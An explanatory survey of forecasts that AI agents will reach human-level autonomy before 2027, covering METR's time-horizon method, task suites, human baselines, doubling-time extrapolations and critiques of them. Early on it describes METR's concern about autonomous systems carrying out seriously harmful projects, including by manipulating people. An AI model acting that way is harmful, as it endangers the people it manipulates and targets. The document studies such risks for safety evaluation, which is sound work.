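# Forecasts of human-level AI autonomy before 2027: their basis, their uncertainty and the timing of rules

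## What autonomy suites measure and what "human-level" can mean

Forecasts of human-level AI autonomy predict when AI agents will do long pieces of skilled work, unaided, about as well as skilled people. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running a command, looking at the result and trying something else. Most of these forecasts rely on autonomy suites, which are sets of tasks that an agent must finish without human help. Several forecasters expected human-level performance before 2027. Companies and legislatures have begun to tie rules to what AI systems can do, or to fixed dates, so it matters what a forecaster means by "human-level". The phrase has at least four very different meanings in this literature.

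### Agents and tasks

The software around the model goes by the name of a scaffold. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a suite of hacking puzzles, describe its working cycle in three steps. The agent reads its memory and writes a response containing a command (act). The computer runs the command and returns some output (execute). The scaffold adds the output to the memory (update), and the cycle starts again. With *m* for memory, *r* for the response, *a* for the action, *s* for the state of the computer and *o* for what the agent observes:

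- *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ = Act(*m*ₜ)
- *s*ₜ, *o*ₜ = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)
- *m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The cycle ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a simple scaffold with only a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. One model's success rate on a programming suite nearly doubled between that scaffold and the best public one, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for work on prompts, tools and computation to bring out a model's best performance.

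A task has three parts: instructions, starter files and a scoring program. In a Cybench task called MOTP, the instructions are to capture a "flag", a secret string held on a small web server, and the starter files include a copy of the server's source code. One file contains a username and password, and another has a bug that lets a visitor bypass the one-time-password check. The copy holds only a dummy flag, so the agent has to find both weaknesses, use them together against the live server and submit the string that comes back. A script then compares the answer with the real flag and awards 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also split their tasks into subtasks, so an agent that finds the faulty file but never gets into the server can earn partial credit.

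### Why evaluators built the suites

Interest in long, unassisted tasks began with a worry about safety. In March 2024 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an example protocol for evaluating "autonomy-related risks". It was concerned with systems that could carry out a seriously harmful project from start to finish without people being the bottleneck, if necessary by hiring or manipulating people to do parts of it. A thief could steal such a system and direct it at a target, so the danger didn't depend on the system escaping or forming bad intentions. METR left out other dangers, such as deepfakes or expert advice to someone planning a pandemic, and recommended separate tests for those.

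METR sorted its tasks by how long they take people. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level above it covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6, at 64 to 256 hours. To score an agent, the evaluator averages its success rate within each level, adds the averages to get *L*, and converts *L* into hours with the formula *H* = 4^*L* / 60. In one of METR's worked examples, an agent succeeds at 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the tasks on levels 0 to 4 and at none on higher levels. Its total is 3.3, which converts to 1.7 hours. Another agent fails three in ten of the tasks that take people several minutes but completes a fifth of the month-long ones, and it scores 2.8 hours. The second agent scores higher despite being less dependable, so an employer might well prefer the first, though a security officer might well worry more about the second.

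METR chose a sliding scale over a single pass mark because it wanted a quantity that people could forecast and that would show a company how much room it had left before it needed stronger precautions. The protocol proposed only one threshold, a cautious one of one hour. If a model scored below that, keeping, using or modestly scaling it up was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. METR did not feel able to defend any rule for matching higher scores to precautions. It also conceded that the hours a task takes a person are "not a great metric" of how hard the task is for a model. Human time is still the measure used, largely because it allows comparison between models of very different ability.

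### Six suites

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's main paper on the subject, combines three of the suites that forecasters use most.

- **HCAST** is a varied collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to 30 hours.
- **RE-Bench** consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours. One asks for a training script to run as fast as possible without a change in its behaviour.
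- **SWAA** has 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote it because the other suites were too hard to register anything for the earliest models.

SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, consists of real issues from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django, limited to those whose solutions a program could check. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

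Cybench has 40 puzzles from professional-level hacking competitions, and the first human team to solve each one took between two minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. The tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are much shorter, and the median one takes a person about 112 seconds. The suite has 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, in spreadsheets, email, web browsers and image editors, which the agent performs with mouse and keyboard actions.

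### The human baseline

Every claim that an agent has reached human level depends on a human baseline, the times or scores that skilled people achieve on the same tasks. METR pays contractors to attempt its tasks. They average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and on HCAST they work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records their screens and pays bonuses for success and speed. It then defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

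Few of the longest tasks, which matter most for the forecasts, have measured human completion times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which people set the baseline. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR's baseline is therefore closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an experienced employee. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had never worked with the software, and the students completed about 72 per cent of the tasks. An agent that completed 80 per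 cent would beat them but might still do worse than an office worker who uses the same spreadsheet program all day. Cybench compares agents with the fastest team in a competition, which is a much higher standard than OSWorld's.

People also fail to finish some of the tasks they start. When Kwa and colleagues scored their contractors the same way they score agents, the contractors' time horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours a task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme made it sensible to give up early. For the same reason, they exclude failed attempts when estimating task lengths, and they accept that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. The contractors' lack of context makes tasks look longer, and it is hard to be sure which error is larger.

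### Time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed 50% (or 80%) of the time. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR now estimates it from a curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures, instead of summing over levels as in the 2024 protocol. If an agent finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and almost none of the twelve-hour ones, its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is shorter, perhaps 25 minutes.

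A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. The agent is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. Its success rate at that length is about 50% overall but varies between tasks. When METR looked at tasks close to one agent's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Separate short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out.

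### Four meanings of "human-level"

The most modest meaning of "human-level" is that an agent matches the expert baseline score on a suite. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals the expert baseline, and Pimpale and colleagues used that score as their threshold. RE-Bench puts the best possible result higher, at about 1.67 on average. Anyone can check a claim to have matched the baseline by running the suite, but what the claim establishes depends on the seven tasks and on the people who set the baseline.

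A more demanding meaning of "human-level" is a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would also surpass them at founding start-ups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an agent with that horizon might pick up the context of a workplace as a person does. But METR's measure is a good deal weaker than Ngo's, because it covers software and research tasks and requires success half the time, whereas Ngo was writing about tasks in general and about beating most experts.

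No suite in use can directly measure a one-month horizon, which is about 167 working hours. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so any claim about a one-month horizon is an extrapolation. It is also unclear what a longer suite should contain. A month of real work usually involves colleagues and a manager, but in a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) said that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human. In the same note, METR warned against reading a horizon as permission to delegate, since some work is worth automating only when the machine succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

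Other forecasters define human level by whether a company could do without its human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how fast AI will take over AI research, centres on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Formally, an AI qualifies if a present-day AI company that replaced all its human coders with the AI, running on 5 per cent of the company's computing power, would move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Because this test compares AI alone with people alone, a company with an Automated Coder could still benefit from employing programmers. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which does all the coding work of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply.

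The Superhuman AI Researcher is the most demanding of the four. A company that had it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The job combines coding with what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. To qualify, an AI must match the research taste of a staff on which every researcher is as good as the best one. It must also be an Automated Coder, so under these definitions a Superhuman AI Researcher cannot arrive before an Automated Coder.

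No suite measures either of the company milestones. To get from a time horizon to an Automated Coder, a forecaster has to guess how long a horizon would be enough, and the AI Futures Project openly says this is a guess. The guess has to account for every difference between suite tasks and ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues list the main differences: in suite tasks, a program scores the result, the environment doesn't change, resources are seldom scarce, nobody else is involved and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.

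An agent could reach the expert baseline on all seven RE-Bench tasks without having to decide which questions are worth asking or how to grade the answers. In one task, it must write a program that computes running totals on a graphics chip as quickly as possible, and it reaches the baseline if its program is as fast as the experts' typical effort. Another task is closer to research, because the agent must predict the best trade-off between a model's size and the length of its training using only much smaller experiments, but people have still chosen the question and written the grading script in advance.

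The same agent might be given forty ideas for improving a company's next model and enough computing power to test three. It may write the code for all forty by the afternoon but then choose three poor ones, or misread an ambiguous result and spend another month on a dead end. If the company's best researchers would have chosen better, the agent is not a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though its RE-Bench score is 1. A forecast of "human-level AI before 2027" would be right about this agent if "human-level" referred to RE-Bench performance, but wrong if it meant being able to replace researchers.

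## METR's 2025 extrapolation of how long a task AI can finish

The best-known forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon comes from Kwa and colleagues. In March 2025 they plotted the time horizons of leading models against the dates on which companies had announced them. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, which reached one month (167 working hours) in mid-2029 when extended. Other forecasts, including *AI 2027*, built on the same trend but arrived at earlier dates. Forecasters disagree mostly about how steep the line is and whether it stays straight.

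### From task results to a horizon

METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs to finish it. For the 2025 paper, it timed people on 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for another 21. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

The next step needs a pass or fail for each task, but some tasks give a score instead. For those, METR set the pass mark at human performance. On RE-Bench, the mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent whose training script ran almost as fast as theirs therefore failed, and a script twice as fast as theirs counted as the same pass as one that just reached the mark.

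For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve, which runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the recorded passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

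On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has an 80% chance of finishing a 12-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task, 20% for a five-hour task and about 6% for a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR has pointed out that, as a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very long tasks and gets no worse at anything else. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which lowers it for short tasks.

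### The line and its extension to 2029

The last step is an ordinary straight-line fit of log horizon against release date, log *h* = *a* + *b* · *d*. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so a single number, the doubling time, describes its growth. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025), a factor of about 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

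To test how much the doubling time depended on the particular tasks, Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from their task families, tasks and runs, and recalculated it for each sample. In 95 per cent of the samples it fell between 166 and 240 days. The horizon of any single model is much less certain, but the errors tend to go in the same direction for every model. If the suite's two-hour tasks were unusually easy, for example, all the models able to attempt them would get horizons that were too long, and the trend line would be too high but no steeper. They therefore trust the slope of the line more than any single model's horizon.

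METR's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The researchers computed the interval by randomly varying the data and the method, for example by resampling the tasks or adding noise to the human times. It doesn't account for whether results on the suite carry over to real work or whether the trend itself will change, which the researchers say make up most of their uncertainty. The interval is therefore a poor guide to how surprising a date outside it would be.

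The paper also estimated that if progress followed the 2024–2025 trend, the one-month horizon would come much earlier, probably in 2027 and possibly as early as late 2026. The o3 model was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the earlier forecast because it relied on only seven frontier models. They noted that training models specifically to act as agents, or using AI to do AI research, might speed up the trend, while slower growth in computing power might slow it.

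METR ran several checks on its task suite. A line fitted only to models from 2023 onwards, without the very short SWAA tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019 when extended backwards. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days. That rate was probably overstated, because annotators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs take, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. METR also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved on both at a similar pace.

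The transcripts help explain the growth. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, about a year later, did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16. An agent that recovers from its mistakes can get through more steps before a mistake ruins the attempt, so it makes sense that this ability would lengthen horizons.

### From one hour to the end of 2026

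Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes a convenient starting point for seeing how much the doubling time matters. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, and METR now puts its horizon at 60 minutes, with a 95% interval of 32 to 106. From that day to 31 December 2026 is 675 days. With a doubling time of *D* days, the horizon on the last day of 2026 would be:

*h* = 1 hour × 2^(675 / *D*)

The table applies this to the long-run doubling time and to three later, faster estimates.

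| Doubling time | Models behind it | Doublings by 31 December 2026 | Horizon on that date | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 | about 9 hours | June 2029 |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 5.2 | about 36 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 6.2 | about 71 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 7.6 | about 197 hours | December 2026 |

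All four rows start from the same model and a one-hour horizon, but after 22 months the fastest row's horizon is more than twenty times the slowest's. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches one long working day at the end of 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches less than half of 167 hours, which leaves it 1.2 doublings short. Reaching 167 hours by the end of 2026 would take 7.4 doublings, or one every 91 days.

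The 89-day doubling time is just short enough to give a one-month horizon by the end of 2026, so someone who expected that could have got the date from METR's own data by fitting only the most recent points. It is the least secure of the four estimates, because METR published it in January 2026 without an uncertainty interval and based it only on models released since 2024.

The result also depends on the starting point, which is uncertain. The 3.6-month row ends at 38 hours if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was really 32 minutes, and at 126 hours, still less than a month, if it was 106 minutes.

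### The measurements of early 2026

For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

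The models themselves had not changed between the two estimates. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35 and 57 per cent shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55 per cent longer and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11 per cent longer. Lower early values and higher later ones made the trend line steeper, which shortened the estimated doubling time. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimate therefore depends partly on the task suite, and can shift by a fifth when the suite changes.

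Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours), with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave its horizon as about 12 hours. If the frontier had started at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 3 hours by then, or about 9 hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months.

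Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an increase that large takes about 13 months, so the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish a model that was on schedule from one that was half a year ahead. Even the low end of the interval, though, was above the 3 hours projected from a doubling every seven months.

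The cause was saturation, meaning that the suite had too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. If an agent finishes nearly all of those, METR has only a few long tasks from which to estimate the point where its success drops to half, and the lengths of most long tasks were themselves estimates. One lucky success or one bad guess about a task's length can then move the horizon by many hours.

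In a note on its modelling choices, METR showed how much they can change the estimates for recent models. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which make it shallower and push the 50% horizon up. Reasonable alternatives to the curve cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised 80% horizons by as much as 100 per cent. Leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15 per cent of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, which would bring 12 hours down to about 7. METR traced this difference to high scores on RE-Bench, which seemed legitimate rather than the result of the model having seen the tasks in training.

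On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), records that the original chart ended with that model. By May the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably, which was about a tenth of the one-month horizon. METR could still show that a model's horizon was well above eight hours, but it could not distinguish 20 hours from 60, the range that mattered for a forecast about the end of the year.

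### The update of November 2026

METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did less well.

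Growth continued on tasks that a program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is rounded and second-hand, so it is not a precise horizon, but it is precise enough to compare with the projections. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, the projected length for 20 November is 8 hours if it doubles every seven months, 29 hours if it doubles every 131 days and 55 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. The long-run trend from 2025 was therefore too low by a factor of about five, and the faster trends that Kwa and colleagues had treated as a side case were much more accurate.

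It is less clear that the trend sped up between January and November. The estimated doubling time fell by about 16 per cent, from 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days), but METR changed the tasks again in November, which could explain the drop. In January, new tasks alone had shortened the estimate by 20 per cent.

A 40-hour work week is also only about a quarter of a 167-hour work month. At the current pace, a frontier horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026 would double twice and reach a month in about July 2027. For a public model to reach a month by 31 December, the horizon would have to quadruple in six weeks. Forecasters who expected a one-month horizon on METR's tasks before 2027 were probably some months too early, while the 2025 extrapolation's central estimate of mid-2029 looks about two years too late. A one-month horizon in 2027 would also fall before the extrapolation's 80%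 interval, which began in mid-2028.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14 per cent. If every length were wrong in the same direction by as much as people vary in working speed, all the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Also accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

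The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, which raises the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by a little over four months at the November pace. Applied to the working week, the same factor gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours, which is still less than a month of work.

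An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If so, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR estimated, its horizons for the latest models would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. METR has data that could settle the question, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

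### Whether a longer task is a harder one

The logistic curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. On this assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size of step as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption and let the data decide the shape. In the simpler of their two statistical models, the chance that an AI succeeds at a task of length *t* is:

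log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here α is the AI's ability. The function *f*, which converts human time into difficulty, is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that can rise at different rates but never fall. METR's version is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. The second model adds item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. This model gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and it accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family.

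It also allows for the correlation between repeated runs by one AI at the same task. If the runs were independent, about 60 per cent of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. In the data, 83 per cent were, so a sixth run by an agent that has failed five times adds little information.

Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI whatever their length, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on task families held back from the fitting. Both models predicted success better than METR's method on all twelve measures, and much of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

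This correction hardly weakens the forecast. The different methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, after a change of scale, match METR's horizons almost exactly. The correction matters more for estimating how fast AI improved in 2023 than for forecasting 2027.

The warning about longer tasks matters for forecasts about 2027. Difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. If there is another range, between a day and a week, where difficulty barely rises, a small improvement in ability would greatly lengthen an agent's horizon. The horizon would seem to stall, even as models improved, if difficulty rose steeply there instead. Most of the distance to a one-month horizon lies beyond 30 hours. METR's November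 tasks cover part of that range, but their lengths are estimates, so errors in them could look like a change in the trend.

### The choice of success rate

The 50% success threshold is a convention, and the length of the horizon depends heavily on it. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones shorten the 80% horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. METR's own alternative curves had made the 80% horizon longer. Moss and METR changed different parts of the model, and their results together suggest that an agent's 80% horizon is uncertain by a factor of several.

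Moss adds that the correction changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, since it too shifts the whole line. That is right if doubling times stay short. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take a year if each doubling takes 3.6 months but nearly two years if each takes seven months.

A more radical proposal, in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, is to drop the fixed success rate. Because people also fail at long tasks, the paper instead measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period, and the paper estimated that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 to 2027.

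This is closer to the everyday meaning of "human-level", but the measure is very unstable, because when two curves slope downwards at nearly the same angle, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If human success falls with task length 0.72 times as steeply as the model's, every doubling of the model's horizon multiplies the crossing point by about 12, which alone would cut a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9. The human curve is also the weakest part of the data, because METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early. If they had persisted, they would have succeeded more often on long tasks and the crossing would have come later.

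### The S-curve that should have levelled off

The objections so far leave the growth itself alone. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed it. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of them GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025:

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁ · *d* + δ₂)

Such a curve looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point, and levels off at γ. Their best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. This fit matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

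Much of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. The S-curve minimises error in the horizon itself. A miss by a factor of two on GPT-2 is then only two seconds, while a miss of 10 per cent on a model with a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few points. Over a short enough stretch, those points can look like a straight line or the middle of an S. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also had no later data to test the curve on, and they presented it as a plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

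The simple S-curve is exactly half as high at its inflection point, 6 June 2025, as at its ceiling. METR had put the horizons of o3 and Grok 4, released on either side of that date, at 94 and 109 minutes on the old suite, so the ceiling should be around three and a half hours. A working week is more than ten times as long. Later data contradicted the curve within weeks, as the whole 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, lies above that ceiling.

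Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two parts, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began to train for with o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for basic abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026, then levels off.

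If the frontier had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached about five hours in July 2026. In the second model, the reasoning part could at most double after its inflection point and the basic part could grow little further, which implies a ceiling of around ten or twelve hours. A frontier of 40 hours in November is well above that ceiling. Like the second model, the 2026 measurements departed from the seven-month trend, but they rose above it, which the model had ruled out.

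The underlying idea still holds, even though the predicted dates were wrong. Ge and colleagues proved that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting as the previous one levels off, produce roughly exponential growth until the last one levels off. On this view, the trend continues only as long as companies keep finding advances as productive as reasoning was. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and adds that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that a real ceiling would be hard to detect in the data before progress reached it.

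## The 2025 forecast of benchmark scores from release dates and ratings

A benchmark score, unlike a time horizon, has a known maximum, so an S-curve is a natural choice for forecasting it. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used one to predict the best agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Their central forecast was that an agent would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench in December 2026. Agents seem to have matched it about a year early, although the comparison needs some care. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast.

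### Six methods and a test on past models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods, each starting from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The two simplest methods predict a benchmark score directly, by fitting an S-curve to the scores of existing models. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score on a particular benchmark.

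The researchers tried two general measures. The first, PC-1, is calculated from many models' scores on many benchmarks, using the weighted combination that best accounts for the differences between models. In earlier research it captured about 80 per cent of the variation. The second is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. As in chess, a model rated *D* points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the votes, which is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and 76 per cent for 200.

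Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasting methods with a backtest, in which a forecaster predicts results that are already known. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public table, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. They chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating, because it was competitive with the alternatives and because release dates and ratings are usually public, while companies often keep their training computation secret. But the six benchmarks consist of questions and short exercises, with no long agent tasks, so the backtest is only weak evidence that the method can forecast agents' performance.

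The chosen method has two equations:

- *R* = *a* + *b* · *d*
- *S* = σ(*k* · (*R* − *R*₀))

Here *R* is the rating of the best model available on date *d*, and *S* is the share of a suite's tasks that an agent built on that model completes. *R*₀ is the rating at which an agent completes half of them, *k* sets the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in the date, the same shape that the one-step method fits directly. The two-step method is useful because far more models have ratings than have scores as agents. Pimpale and colleagues had results from their own SWE-bench scaffold for only 17 models. With two steps, they could estimate the pace of progress from the ratings and use the agent results only for the second equation.

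Near the top of the S-curve, each further point on the benchmark requires a larger gain in rating. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, going from 90 to 95 per cent takes nearly twice as large a gain as going from 50 to 60. A forecast of when agents will reach 90 per cent therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve near the top, where the researchers had little or no data in early 2025.

### Low and high elicitation

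Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The low forecast assumes the simple scaffold they had built, with no extra computation while the agent works. The high forecast is based on the best published scores, which usually came from a scaffold designed for the benchmark. For RE-Bench they made only a low forecast, because METR had put little work into elicitation and nobody had published anything better.

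| Suite | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold | Central date for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 |

Better elicitation brings forward the forecast date for a 90 per cent score by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified, but by only six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because people had done little work to raise Cybench scores. If so, the "high" forecast for Cybench does not show what good elicitation could achieve.

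### Why the intervals lean late

The researchers computed 95 per cent intervals by resampling their data 10,000 times. The three main intervals all extend much further after the central date than before it. For a score of 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the interval runs from October 2025 to September 2027, or from five months before the central date to 18 months after. For Cybench, it runs from April 2026 to April 2029. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, it runs from August 2025 to May 2033, or from 16 months before the central date to more than six years after.

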